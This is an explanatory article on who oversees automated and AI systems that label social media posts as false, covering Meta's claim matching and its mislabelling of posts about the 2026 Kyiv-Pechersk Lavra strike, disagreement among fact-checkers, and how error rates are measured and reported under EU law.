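# Who oversees AI systems that label content as false

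## How a post comes to be labelled false

Social media companies attach labels to posts that they, or people working with them, judge to be false, misleading or missing context. On Facebook and Instagram, which both belong to Meta, the label may read "false information" and point to an article by a fact-checker. On X, formerly Twitter, it is a short correction written by other users. Platforms often show labelled posts to fewer people. Each label is based on a verdict, which is the judgement (true, false, misleading and so on) that a person or a system makes about a claim.

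Labelling is milder than deletion. Meta deletes misinformation that is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interference with political processes, according to its *Community Notes PAO* (2026), and much of the rest stays up, some of it with a label. Meta says it does not ban all misinformation because such a rule would be "unenforceable, as we don't have perfect access to information" (quoted in Čejková, *Meta's Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation*, 2026). The company has also shifted towards labelling, according to Čejková. In July 2024 it moved its section on manipulated media from the list of things it removes to the list of things it labels.

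Platforms and their users rely on AI because of the volume of posts. Checking one claim properly takes a person a lot of work, and the same claim can circulate in "thousands or millions of copies", as Facebook put it in a passage quoted by Columbia Journalism Review. Software can apply one person's verdict to all those copies or produce its own. There are now four arrangements in use, which differ in who makes the judgement, who acts on it and who can reverse it.

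### Four routes to a verdict

Outside the United States, a fact-check label on Facebook or Instagram begins with a human fact-checker at an independent organisation. The fact-checker picks a post, calls sources, consults public data or authenticates the pictures, and then rates the post False, Altered, Partly False, Missing Context, Satire or True. According to Meta's *How fact-checking works* (2025), Meta then adds a notice to the post and uses software to find and label other posts that are "the same or almost exactly the same", a process called claim matching. For pictures, such software typically reduces each image to a string of numbers and treats two images as copies if their numbers are close enough, with the threshold set by an engineer. Instagram's *Reducing the distribution of false information* describes the labelling of identical content across Threads, Instagram and Facebook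 as automatic, so a copy can be labelled without anyone looking at it first.

Meta generally does not extend a notice to a post that makes a similar claim in different words, because a small change of phrasing can turn a false claim into a true one. The fact-checker judges the original post, and Meta decides what counts as a copy and what happens to it. Neil Brown, president of the Poynter Institute, insisted in PolitiFact, which Poynter owns, that fact-checking outlets offered independent review while Meta set its own tools and rules. The fact-checker can undo a label by revising the rating, but if the software has matched the wrong post, the rating needs no revision and Meta has to remove the label.

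A platform can also try to predict whether a post is false before anyone has reviewed it. A classifier (a program trained on examples to sort items into categories) or a language model can score each post for how likely it is to be false. Meta's version uses people's responses to a post, including whether they flag it as false or write comments expressing disbelief. These signals reflect readers' reactions at least as much as the accuracy of the claim, and a true but startling report might well attract disbelief. Meta does not apply a fact-check label based on the score alone. According to Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation*, the company sends the post to fact-checkers and may rank it lower until they review it. Before that review, any demotion is based on the judgement of Meta's own model, and only Meta can reverse it. The poster may not know about the demotion, since the notices Meta describes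 accompany content that a fact-checker has already rated.

Chatbots let users get a verdict without waiting for the platform. Someone who doubts a post on X can ask Grok, the chatbot built into the site, or Perplexity, an AI search service, whether it is true. The model makes the judgement, and its answer appears in the thread or on the user's screen. Nobody acts on that judgement to restrict the post, which keeps its reach, and readers decide what to do with the information. The developer can correct the model, but this does not change answers already given, and a user who suspects a mistake can do little beyond asking again. Cameron Martel, a marketing professor at Johns Hopkins University who studies warning labels, thinks such systems are useful against old, well-debunked myths but weak on breaking news (Glauser, *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*,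 2026).

On the fourth route, an AI system writes a correction and supplies the evidence, and people decide whether it is published. Community Notes is a system on X, later adopted in similar form by Meta, in which users write corrections to posts and other users rate them. An AI note writer is an automated account that submits notes to the same process. A note appears in public only when raters who usually disagree find it helpful, a scoring rule known as bridging. Around 10 per cent of notes on X are published, according to Mündges (2026) in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*. The platform's scoring program publishes the note, which can be taken down if enough raters later find it unhelpful.

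### The Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra labels

A case from June 2026 shows how claim matching can go wrong even when the human verdict is correct. At 01:50 on 15 June, during a mass bombardment of Kyiv, a Russian Geran-2 drone struck the Dormition Cathedral in the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a monastery complex founded in the eleventh century and on UNESCO's heritage list. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU shows wreckage of 'Geran' drone used by russia* identifies the drone from pieces of fuselage and engine found at the site. *AI images falsely claim Kyiv monastery strike was staged* (Paternoster and Thomas, 2026) records that Russian authorities blamed a US-made Patriot missile. Neither government disputed the damage to the cathedral.

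The same day, pro-Kremlin accounts began sharing pictures that appeared to show photographers setting up tripods on nearby roofs before the strike. The posts presented the pictures as evidence that Ukraine had staged the attack. Paternoster and Thomas, from Euronews's fact-checking team, ran two of them through OpenAI's image verification tool, which detected SynthID, an invisible watermark that OpenAI's image generators embed in their output. The pictures also showed the cathedral with a green roof, but the real one is brown.

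Agence France-Presse (AFP), a news agency that takes part in Meta's fact-checking programme, published its own check of three images, according to The Kyiv Independent's *How one questionable photo fueled confusion over Russia's attack on Kyiv Lavra* (2026). Two showed the photographers, and the third showed flames rising between the cathedral's domes at night. OpenAI's tools found signs of a SynthID watermark in the third image as well.

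Metropolitan Yevstratii Zoria, spokesperson for the Orthodox Church of Ukraine, posted that picture while the attack was still going on. He later said that he could not remember who had sent it to him and that he had no idea AI might have produced it. Because it was among the first images of the fire, Ukrainian newsrooms republished it widely. Pro-Kremlin accounts meanwhile passed it off as the shot that the supposed photographers had been waiting to take. The same picture therefore illustrated both a true report and a false story. The Kyiv Independent could not establish where it came from or whether a Russian operation had made it.

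Facebook and Instagram first restricted posts that contained this image. On 25 June Instagram flagged one from the Kyiv Independent. The labels then spread to posts about the attack that had authentic photographs and accurate text, again citing the AFP check. Nataliia Shknieieva, who lives in Sydney, shared the news on her Facebook page and was notified that her post was false, as were other Ukrainians in Australia, according to SBS's *How do social media platforms fact-check content, and is it working?* (2026). Serhii Shumylo, a Ukrainian academic, wrote that Facebook seemed to be running a targeted operation to block reports of the bombing. A Meta spokesperson told the Kyiv Independent that a technical error had put the ratings on the wrong content and that the company had removed them. By the time the newspaper published its account, the posts it knew of appeared to be back to normal.

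AFP's verdict concerned particular images, and the watermark evidence supports it. It is harder to say whether the label on the Kyiv Independent's own post was correct. The picture was probably AI-made or AI-edited, so the software seems to have matched it correctly. But the post reported a fire that really happened, and a reader who saw "false information" on it could easily have concluded that the fire was invented. The labels on authentic photographs can't be defended as correct matches, because those were different pictures of the same building and Meta's published rule limits matching to identical or nearly identical content.

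Meta did not tell the newspaper what the technical error was. The software's threshold for matching images may have been too loose, so that it treated different pictures of the burning cathedral as the same one. Or the rating may have become attached to something else that many of the posts shared, such as a link or some text. The difference matters for judging the system, because a loose threshold would cause the same trouble at every heavily photographed event, while a misplaced rating might be a one-off mistake.

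### Names for the errors

The vocabulary for counting such mistakes comes from statistics.

- False positive: a true or acceptable post that gets a "false" label.
- False negative: a false post that gets no label.
- Precision: the share of labelled posts that deserved the label.
- Recall: the share of false posts that got a label.
- Base rate: the share of all posts examined that are in fact false.

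Suppose a platform examines 10,000 posts, of which 200 are false, a base rate of 2 per cent. Its software labels 250 posts as false, and 150 of them are. Precision is 150 out of 250, or 60 per cent, and recall is 150 out of 200, or 75 per cent. The other 100 labels are wrong, and 50 false posts circulate without a label.

The authentic photographs of the Lavra were false positives. Columbia Journalism Review found false negatives in an earlier test of Facebook's matching. The Associated Press had checked a meme that blamed the murder of a Black teenager in Chicago on "other Black kids", and had found that the investigation was still open. The reviewers then found 23 instances of the meme that Facebook's software had failed to match to the version already checked. Loosening the match would catch more of these copies, but it would also affect more bystanders like Shknieieva. Neither case gives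 an error rate, because nobody has published a count of the mislabelled Lavra posts, and calculating a rate from the 23 missed memes would require the number that Facebook caught.

### What a label does to posters and readers

The notice is often the smaller part of the penalty for the poster. Under Meta's *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content* (2025), content rated False, Altered or Partly False may appear lower in people's feeds, with the heaviest demotion for the first two ratings. Meta also keeps this content out of recommendation pages such as Explore and Reels and rejects it in advertisements. Posts that the software has matched to a rated one get the same treatment. Meta ranked the Lavra posts lower, dropped them from recommendations and in some cases cut off their earnings.

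If someone repeatedly posts content rated False or Altered, Meta shows all their posts lower in the feed for 90 days. Pages, groups and websites that do so lose the ability to earn money or advertise. Meta does not say how many posts count as "repeatedly". If a person posts much the same thing several times and the ratings arrive close together, Meta may count only one penalty. This exception could matter a lot to a newsroom that ran a dozen pictures of one fire and had them all mislabelled.

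The penalties look uneven. The Social Science Research Council's *(De)monetizing Repeat Disinformers* analyzes 290 Facebook pages that each drew at least ten fact-checks between 2020 and 2025. Some accounts collected as many as 30 "false" ratings before Meta paused their pay, and Meta invited accounts with as many as 464 fact-checks to join an invitation-only scheme for earning money from their posts. Some of the Lavra posts, by contrast, lost income over a rating that should never have applied to them. The comparison suggests that the penalty for a label depends heavily on whose post is labelled. The sample consists of repeat offenders, though, and does not show how Meta treats an ordinary account.

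The best data on how labels affect readers come from a study led by Martel, which Glauser dates to 2023. More than 14,000 people in the United States looked at true and false headlines and said whether they believed them or would share them. Half saw warning labels on false headlines and half did not. The labels cut belief in the false headlines by nearly 28 per cent and willingness to share them by roughly 25 per cent. Among people with little trust in fact-checkers, the labels still reduced sharing by more than 16 per cent. Martel and David Rand published the results in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024 as *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*.

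These are answers to survey questions, and people may not share what they say they would. Evidence from Facebook itself is consistent with the survey results. Indicator's *An 18-month study found that fact-checking on Facebook reduced engagement* covers French research that compared stories AFP had checked with similar stories it had not, and found that engagement fell after a fact-check. The two groups may have differed from the start, because AFP skipped some stories for lack of definitive evidence and others for lack of time. The research also cannot separate the effect of the notice from that of the demotion, whose exact mechanism Meta has not disclosed.

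A warning can reduce belief in a false headline by about a quarter, and a warning on a true headline probably reduces belief too. Martel's participants saw warnings on false headlines, so the figure does not apply directly to true ones. But a reader scrolling past a photograph of the burning cathedral had no quick way to tell whether its label was correct.

### The move from fact-checkers to notes

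Until 2025 Meta ran fact-checking partnerships in the United States as well as abroad. In January of that year, days before Donald Trump began his second term as president, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that the company would replace the American partnerships with Community Notes, and presented the change as a return to free expression. PolitiFact counted ten American partners with contracts at stake, and similar arrangements in about 119 countries. Meta began testing the notes in March. Three weeks later they started to appear publicly and the American programme closed, according to Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026). Meta also stopped demoting fact-checked content for people in the United States, apart from certain hoaxes, and stopped counting strikes against American accounts that share it.

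The old system continues elsewhere. According to Meta's *Our approach to misinformation*, it includes more than 90 certified organisations working in more than 60 languages. That is why a check by a French agency could still lead to labels on posts in Kyiv and Sydney in 2026.

X never had a programme quite like Meta's and has relied on Community Notes for years. In 2025 it began allowing AI to write notes but left the rating to people.

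It is doubtful that notes reach the same falsehoods as fact-checkers, at least on Meta's platforms. Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (2026) found notes on 3.0 per cent of the Instagram posts that AFP's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025. The equivalent figure for X was 20.5 per cent. The posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Meta replied that on a given day it puts notes on twice as many posts as it used to label under the American fact-checking programme, and that its system is younger than X's. Both sets of figures can be right if Meta's contributors are mostly correcting other posts.

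In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries of Latin America. It is not showing the notes to the public yet, and fact-checking there continues unchanged, but the company says it will look at "transitioning our third-party fact checking program" once it is confident in the product, as Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* reports. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, had advised caution in March. Its *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026) identifies possible gains for free expression, but also says expansion could do harm under repressive governments, during certain elections and in ongoing conflicts. Where Meta does end its partnerships, the matching software will have no new fact-checkers' ratings from those countries to copy. Both mislabelling of the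 Lavra kind and correct labels on copies of hoaxes should then become rarer there.

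## What a "false" label can be checked against

To calculate how often labels are wrong, someone must first decide which posts were false. Those decisions are the reference standard, and any mistakes in them carry over into the error rate. Suppose two careful fact-checkers rate the same 100 posts and disagree about 35. Software that copied one fact-checker perfectly would have an error rate of zero measured against that person's verdicts and 35 per cent measured against the other's.

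A "false" label can be checked against four main things: the verdicts of professional fact-checkers, the votes of a politically balanced panel of ordinary people, primary records (statutes, transcripts, official statistics, original footage), and later events.

### Professional fact-checkers

Researchers often treat a fact-checker's verdict as the right answer. Professional fact-checkers look for evidence, publish it and can correct their articles, and platforms already act on their verdicts. In April 2020, Facebook put warnings on about 50 million pieces of content about COVID-19, based on around 7,500 articles (Rosen, 2020, *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*). That is an average of more than 6,000 warnings per article, and software copies a verdict whether or not it is sound.

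Most studies of agreement look for claims that two organisations checked separately. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker, which gives misleading statements between one and four "Pinocchios". Both had checked only one statement in ten. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) lists the counts for that comparison as 1,503 fact-checks, 77 overlaps and 49 matching ratings. It also cites research on Brazil's 2022 presidential election, in which five organisations overlapped on 142 fact-checks and agreed on 97.

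Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, used software to match 749 pairs of claims from the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes. The ratings were identical for 521 pairs. The researchers read the other 228. In 98, the ratings differed because the sites use different scales, with Snopes having extra ratings such as Miscaptioned and Satire. In 59, the sites had stressed different parts of the claim, and in 13, Snopes had found the claim unproven while PolitiFact rejected it. Another 57 pairs were not the same claim, and excluding them raises the share of identical ratings to about 75 per cent.

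Only one pair of verdicts from Snopes and PolitiFact contradicted each other. Ben Carson, a Republican politician, wrote in 2014 that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. Both sites checked whether he had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes took "anyone" to mean illegal immigrants and rated the claim Mostly True. PolitiFact thought the word could cover any American and rated it Mostly False. Nobody disputed what Carson had written. Fact-checkers' verdicts are a poor standard for checking a label on this claim, because the "right" answer depends on which site the tester picks.

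Agreement looks weaker when researchers hire fact-checkers to rate a fixed set of posts. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) had three professionals research 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had selected, partly because they seemed likely to be false. The fact-checkers rated each article as true, misleading, false or can't tell. All three chose the same rating for 49.3 per cent of articles, two of the three agreed on 42.0 per cent, and all three differed on 8.7 per cent. On average, a pair of fact-checkers agreed about 63 per cent of the time. In *Fact-check?*, a study of the chatbot Grok, Wack and Warren (2026) report that three professionals who rated 188 posts from X agreed 59.3 per cent of the time.

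| Source of the figure | Raters | Claims compared | Same rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim, counts from Altuncu and colleagues | PolitiFact, Washington Post | 77 | 64% |
| Altuncu and colleagues, on Brazil | Five organisations | 142 | 68% |
| Lee and colleagues | Snopes, PolitiFact | 749 | 70% |
| Allen and colleagues | Three hired professionals | 207 | 63% (average pair) |
| Wack and Warren, on the Grok study | Three hired professionals | 188 | 59% |

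A system that imitated one professional fact-checker perfectly would still disagree with another on roughly one claim in three, and a test that counted every mismatch as an error would mark all of those claims wrong. Some of the agreement between fact-checkers is also due to chance. Statisticians correct for this with measures such as kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means complete agreement. Allen and colleagues' fact-checkers scored 0.38.

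Expert evaluators in *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, scored 0.39 on a similar measure. Senior fact-checkers later rechecked more than 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and the experts had called true. The AI was right or the claim was ambiguous in 60 per cent of them. For instance, one report said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained. All of these cases counted as AI errors under the experts' original verdicts, so a system that is better informed than its judges can look worse than it is.

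Lee and colleagues' single contradiction is compatible with the low scores of the hired fact-checkers. A claim that two organisations both choose to check is probably prominent and reasonably checkable, whereas an algorithm also selects articles that are hard to judge. New articles are also difficult to rate. Aslett and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, needed verdicts on articles just after publication, before any fact-checking site had checked them, so they hired up to six professionals to rate each one. The raters were unanimous on 44.62 per cent of 265 articles, as The Washington Stand's *Studies Show Professional Fact-Checking Is Subjective* (2024) reports from the supplementary data. Software that scores every new post is in much the same position as these raters.

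Another weakness of published fact-checks as a standard is that few of them concern true claims. Lee and colleagues found True or Mostly True ratings on 11 per cent of PolitiFact's articles and 29 per cent of Snopes's. But people doubt plenty of true posts. Wack and Warren studied 19,042 posts that X users had asked Grok to verify and on which it gave a clear verdict, and Grok judged 51.4 per cent of them true. Grok makes mistakes, but the true share barely changed when the researchers used another AI system's judgements on a sample. A test built from published fact-checks will measure missed falsehoods quite well but false positives poorly, because it contains so few true posts.

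### Why "half true" divides fact-checkers

Lim found that PolitiFact and the Post agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements rated "Half True" or "Mostly False". Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, found the same pattern in ratings of statements by Donald Trump. When PolitiFact gave its harshest rating, "pants on fire", the Post nearly always gave its harshest rating too. Statements that PolitiFact rated "half true" received between two and four Pinocchios from the Post, apparently at random.

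Part of the explanation is that a slightly harsher rater turns "half true" into "mostly false" but can't give a rating below the bottom of the scale. The two sites' scales also don't match exactly. Angie Holan of PolitiFact told Poynter (2017) that Two Pinocchios could be equivalent to Half True or Mostly False. An early version of Lim's study split both scales in half and reported that 20 per cent of the claims both sites had checked had received "completely opposite" ratings. Poynter pointed out that neither site had rated a claim true that the other rated false. About half of the "opposite" pairs were adjacent ratings on either side of the split.

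Claims get middle ratings because they are partly right, and a rater has to decide how much each part counts. In 2022 a claim circulated that members of Congress had given themselves a 21 per cent pay raise. Their salaries had not changed since 2009, but a spending bill had increased their office budgets. Snopes rated the claim False and PolitiFact rated it Mostly False. They agreed on the facts but weighed the office budgets differently, and no document could show which rating was right.

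AI systems also disagree about verdicts. Lenz, a fact-checking platform, gave 1,000 claims to five leading models. All five returned a usable verdict on 997 of them, and they were unanimous about half the time on clearly true or false claims and roughly one time in ten on those in between. Some organisations, including Full Fact in Britain, avoid the problem by publishing a sentence or more instead of a category, according to *Show Me the Work* (2025). A platform can't easily do that while its penalties depend on the category, as Meta's do. Under such penalties, a poster can lose a good deal of reach over a disagreement between neighbouring ratings.

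### A balanced panel

Allen and colleagues also tested whether ordinary people could do the fact-checkers' job. They recruited 1,128 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Each person rated the accuracy of 20 articles, spending about 36 seconds on each, whereas the fact-checkers had spent up to half an hour. Half of the recruits saw only the headline and opening lines, and the other half also saw who had published the article. The researchers then averaged the ratings within small groups balanced between Democrats and Republicans.

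The three professionals' accuracy scores had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another, where 1 would be a perfect match. A panel of eight laypeople who had seen the publisher's name had a correlation of 0.58 with the professionals' average, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0.62, and a panel of 22 reached 0.66. This comparison slightly favors the laypeople, because averaging the professionals' scores evens out some of their individual differences. If the three professionals' scores varied about equally, the 22 laypeople's correlation with a single professional would be roughly 0.57, which is still impressive for people who did no research. Ten lay ratings cost about 90 cents.

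A panel's accuracy comes almost entirely from averaging its members' ratings. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports that individual workers rated politicians' statements with agreement scores between 0.066 and 0.131, barely above chance. Pooling the ratings tends to cancel out their errors, provided they don't all err in the same direction. Allen and colleagues cite a survey in which 70 per cent of Republicans considered fact-checkers biased. The panel's main attraction is that, being half Republican, it is harder to accuse of that bias.

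The evidence for the panel's accuracy is its agreement with fact-checkers, so that evidence can't show that the panel is right when the fact-checkers are wrong. When the fact-checkers disagreed about an article, the panel was also much worse at predicting their majority verdict. Facebook chose the articles, and the researchers could not inspect how it chose them. Balance is easier to define in a country with two parties of similar size than in one where a majority could outvote a minority on claims about that minority.

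A panel is a bad judge of exact details. Allen and colleagues give the example of whether the Pacific Ocean is at most 34,000 or 36,000 feet deep. Both figures sound plausible, and pooling guesses from people who don't know is a strange way to determine a depth that a survey of the ocean floor has already measured.

### Primary records

An auditor can check claims like that directly against the record. Annotators for *TSVer* (2025), who judged claims against series of official-style figures, agreed with a kappa of 0.77, about twice that of Allen and colleagues' professionals. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the two studies used different versions of kappa, and *TSVer*'s can give higher values when most claims fall into one category. Still, one would expect higher agreement when all the annotators are reading the same figures.

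The records used to check a claim may also contain nothing relevant to it. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five medical experts each checked the same five health claims against research abstracts. In 20 of the 25 judgements, the expert found no relevant abstract, and the experts' judgements did not converge even after several rounds of improving the task.

Other claims can't be checked against a record alone. FactCheck.org rated an interview "partly false" for saying that a planned World Health Organization agreement on pandemics "threatens national sovereignty". The Family Research Council, the conservative Christian group that had posted the interview, cited articles of the draft on sharing vaccines and settling disputes. FactCheck.org replied that these were international obligations and left countries free to set their own policies. This account comes from The Washington Stand,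 the group's own outlet, but the disagreement is clear. Both sides could quote the same draft, but they disagreed about whether such obligations threaten sovereignty.

### What later events show

Some claims cannot be settled at first but can be settled later. On 9 April 2021, Snopes gave a rating of Unproven to a claim that the rapper DMX had taken a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. PolitiFact rated the claim False three days later, and both ratings may have been correct when they were published.

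It is harder to check labels on predictions. PolitiFact rated Barack Obama's promise "If you like your health care plan, you can keep it" True in 2008 and named it Lie of the Year in 2013, according to the political news site IVN. By 2013, PolitiFact could see what had happened to people's plans. In 2008 there was no outcome to check, so a rating of True could only have meant that the proposal, as described, would let people keep their plans. Later events are a bad standard for judging the 2008 rating because they don't show what a fact-checker could have known at the time.

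The best-known reversal by a platform concerns the origin of COVID-19. On 8 February 2021, after consulting health bodies including the World Health Organization, Facebook extended the list of false claims it would remove from its apps. The additions included the claims that the disease was "man-made or manufactured" and that vaccines don't work. On 26 May Facebook dropped the man-made claim from the list, citing "ongoing investigations into the origin". President Joe Biden had just ordered his own inquiry, according to Reuters' *Facebook no longer banning posts calling coronavirus 'man-made'* (2021).

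Facebook's reversal conceded, in effect, that the company had treated an open question as closed for three and a half months. It does not show that Facebook censored the truth, as people often say. Facebook never said the claim was true, and "man-made" is a narrower idea than a laboratory leak, since a natural virus can escape from a laboratory too. An auditor who used Facebook's list as the standard would have counted the removals as correct in March but not in June. A fair audit needs a category for unsettled claims and must judge each decision by the evidence available on its date.

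### Uscinski and Butler against the fact-checkers

Some political scientists think such problems invalidate fact-checking as a whole. Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, object that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as if it were one, and that they rate predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the event. They think these habits reflect an assumption that facts are unambiguous and need no interpretation. A fact-checker who believes this will mistake a politician's different reading of the evidence for a lie. Uscinski and Butler call this a "naïve political epistemology", where epistemology means a theory of how people know what is true. They also criticise how fact-checkers choose statements. A tally of one politician's falsehoods partly reflects which statements the fact-checkers chose.

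Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replies that the critics made a selection error of their own by drawing examples from outlets that don't check facts regularly or consistently. She also accuses them of generalising from anecdotes without counting. Her own count found high consistency between fact-checkers. It used political advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 presidential campaigns and treated every degree of inaccuracy as the same, so it didn't measure agreement on the middle ratings, where most disagreement occurs.

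Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)*, responds that agreement among fact-checkers does not show that they are accurate, because those who share a political outlook might agree because they share its mistakes. He also says that Amazeen ignores the difference between verifiable facts and claims about the future or about what caused a social or economic change.

Uscinski is right that agreement among fact-checkers alone proves little. But Allen and colleagues' panel makes shared bias a less convincing explanation, because a politically balanced group matched the professionals about as well as the professionals matched one another. Democrats still agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did. Uscinski seems to have the stronger argument about predictions and causes, and Obama's promise about health plans is a good example. Splitting statements that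 contain several facts and rating each part would address the objection about them.

The objection about selection is partly a matter of resources. The Post's database of Trump's false statements, which tried to cover everything he said in office, contained 77.4 per cent of the statements that PolitiFact had rated half true or worse, according to Markowitz and colleagues. Although selection doesn't make any particular verdict wrong, it makes a collection of verdicts a poor sample, and so a poor basis for calculating an error rate.

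### Jokes, half-truths and synthetic pictures

Trump once said that he had won awards for environmental protection. He had received one for donating land in New York State after not building a golf course there. PolitiFact called the claim half true, and the Washington Post gave it four Pinocchios. Records can establish what the award was for, but whether the claim misleads people also depends on what they take it to mean. Ordinary people are good at judging what a sentence conveys to other ordinary people, so a tester could ask a balanced panel what they understood by the claim and then check that belief against the record.

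Satire is deliberately false. Snopes and Meta each have a separate rating for it, but PolitiFact's six-point scale does not. On a scale that runs only from true to false, jokes are rated false, and software trained on such ratings will learn to label jokes as false. A headline on a satirical website is a joke, but a screenshot of it without the site's name may be a hoax, and a standard that stores only the text will give both the same answer.

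The fire at the Lavra cathedral was real, but the picture of it was made by AI, so the post needs two verdicts, true for the fire and false for the picture. If the standard allows only one verdict per post, the tester's choice will be wrong about either the fire or the picture.

### "There is no neutral truth"

A more sweeping argument than Uscinski and Butler's would rule out talk of errors altogether. It goes like this:

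1. Every verdict depends on choices about which claim to check, what its words mean, what counts as evidence and how much inaccuracy makes it false.
2. People's politics influence those choices.
3. Nobody can make the choices from a neutral position.
4. A label is an error only if it conflicts with a verdict reached from a neutral position.
5. So no label can be called an error.

The Carson case shows that the first premise is true. The second has some support, because the correlation for the professionals in Allen and colleagues' study was 0.69 on non-political articles but only 0.56 on political ones. The third is plausible for a phrase like "threatens national sovereignty" and for the line between "half true" and "mostly false".

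The argument fails at its fourth premise. To call a label wrong, people need only agree on how to test that particular claim, and political opponents often do. They can check whether Carson wrote the sentence in 2014. If a video supposedly of last night's bombing was online two years ago, it shows something else, whatever the viewer's politics. When Markowitz and his three co-authors independently checked ten of Trump's statements without looking at published fact-checks, they agreed completely on eight. On the other two, three of them said false and the fourth leaned the same way but thought the evidence too ambiguous.

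A label can also be wrong by the platform's own rules. Meta withdrew its labels from authentic photographs of the Lavra because they had been put on the wrong content, a mistake people could see without a theory of truth. If no label could be an error, people who object to labels would also have no grounds for complaint, including the Family Research Council, which says its "partly false" label was undeserved.

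The easiest cases to check are a small share of what people ask about. In Wack and Warren's data, 4.6 per cent of the queries that Grok answered were about who said a quotation, 5 per cent were about whether an image or video was authentic, and 89.8 per cent were about whether a claim was true. Many of those claims depend on a date or a number and are just as easy to test. Others are closer to the dispute over sovereignty. For those, *The future of fact-checking in the algorithmic society* (Stremlau, Mota and Gonzalez, 2026) describes a proposal that AI systems should set out the competing interpretations and their assumptions without choosing between them. An auditor could similarly report contested claims separately from the error rate. Otherwise the rate will depend partly on the auditor's politics, and readers won't be able to tell how much.

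## Error rates and what platforms report about them

Once an auditor has decided which posts count as false, they can calculate several different error rates from the same counts of correct and incorrect labels. A platform that publishes only one of these rates can make a poor system look good without misstating anything.

### One classifier, several error rates

Suppose a classifier examines 1,000,000 posts, of which 10,000 (1 per cent) are false. It catches 90 per cent of the false posts and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the 990,000 acceptable ones. That makes 9,000 correct labels and 19,800 wrong ones, so its precision (the share of its labels that are correct) is 31 per cent. Most of the labels are wrong, even though the classifier flags few of the acceptable posts, because acceptable posts outnumber false ones by 99 to 1.

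An engineer can make the classifier more cautious by raising the score a post needs before it gets a label. Suppose the stricter version catches half of 10,000 false posts and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of 990,000 acceptable ones. It makes 5,000 correct labels and 990 wrong ones, a precision of 83 per cent, but it misses the other 5,000 false posts.

| Setting | Correct labels | Wrong labels | False posts missed | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
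|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose threshold | 9,000 | 19,800 | 1,000 | 31% | 90% | 97.9% |
| Strict threshold | 5,000 | 990 | 5,000 | 83% | 50% | 99.4% |
| No labels at all | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | none | 0% | 99.0% |

Which threshold is better depends on how much harm a wrong label does. The loose one catches 4,000 more false posts than the strict one but also produces 18,810 more wrong labels, nearly five for each extra false post it catches. Someone who regards a label as a mild nudge might accept that, but a newsroom that loses reach and income with each label probably wouldn't.

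The last column gives accuracy in the literal sense, the share of all posts that the program handled correctly. A program that never labels anything scores 99 per cent, higher than the loose classifier. For this reason, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) argue in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that literal accuracy is unsuitable when one class of posts is much larger than the other.

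Precision also depends on the base rate. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the share of acceptable posts wrongly flagged, then:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

With the loose threshold, *r* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.02. Precision is 31 per cent when 1 per cent of posts are false, 83 per cent when 10 per cent are, and 98 per cent when half are. A developer who tests the classifier on 500 false posts and 500 true ones will therefore measure a precision of about 98 per cent, but if only 1 per cent of the posts on a platform are false, most of the labels its users see will be wrong.

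Real base rates can be well below 1 per cent. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07 to 0.08 per cent. At a base rate of 0.1 per cent, the loose classifier's precision would be about 4 per cent. The base rate for misinformation is harder to measure, because someone has to check a large sample of posts first. A consortium of fact-checking organisations and a Spanish university attempted this in Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026).

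An error rate can also look very different depending on the denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1 per cent of the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram, and that about one removal in ten was a mistake. Both can be true because Meta removes less than 1 per cent of all content. The first figure is relevant to someone wondering whether their next post will be wrongly removed, and the second to someone whose post has just been removed.

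### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to explain their moderation decisions, report on them and let users challenge them. Under Article 15, the reports must include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of any automated moderation. Article 42 requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to report every six months and to break the accuracy indicators down by official EU language.

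When Wei and colleagues examined the law in 2023, it didn't specify which posts a platform should test its system on or whose verdicts should count as correct. Platforms also chose their own report formats. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) then imposed a common template. The largest platforms first used it in reports covering July to December 2025, which were due by the end of February 2026. Reports on the first half of 2026 were due by the end of August.

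The template requires platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall in separate rows for each automated system, and to describe how they calculated them. This is an improvement on a single accuracy figure. But the template lets each platform choose its own reference standard and sample, so two companies can fill in the same row with quite different measurements.

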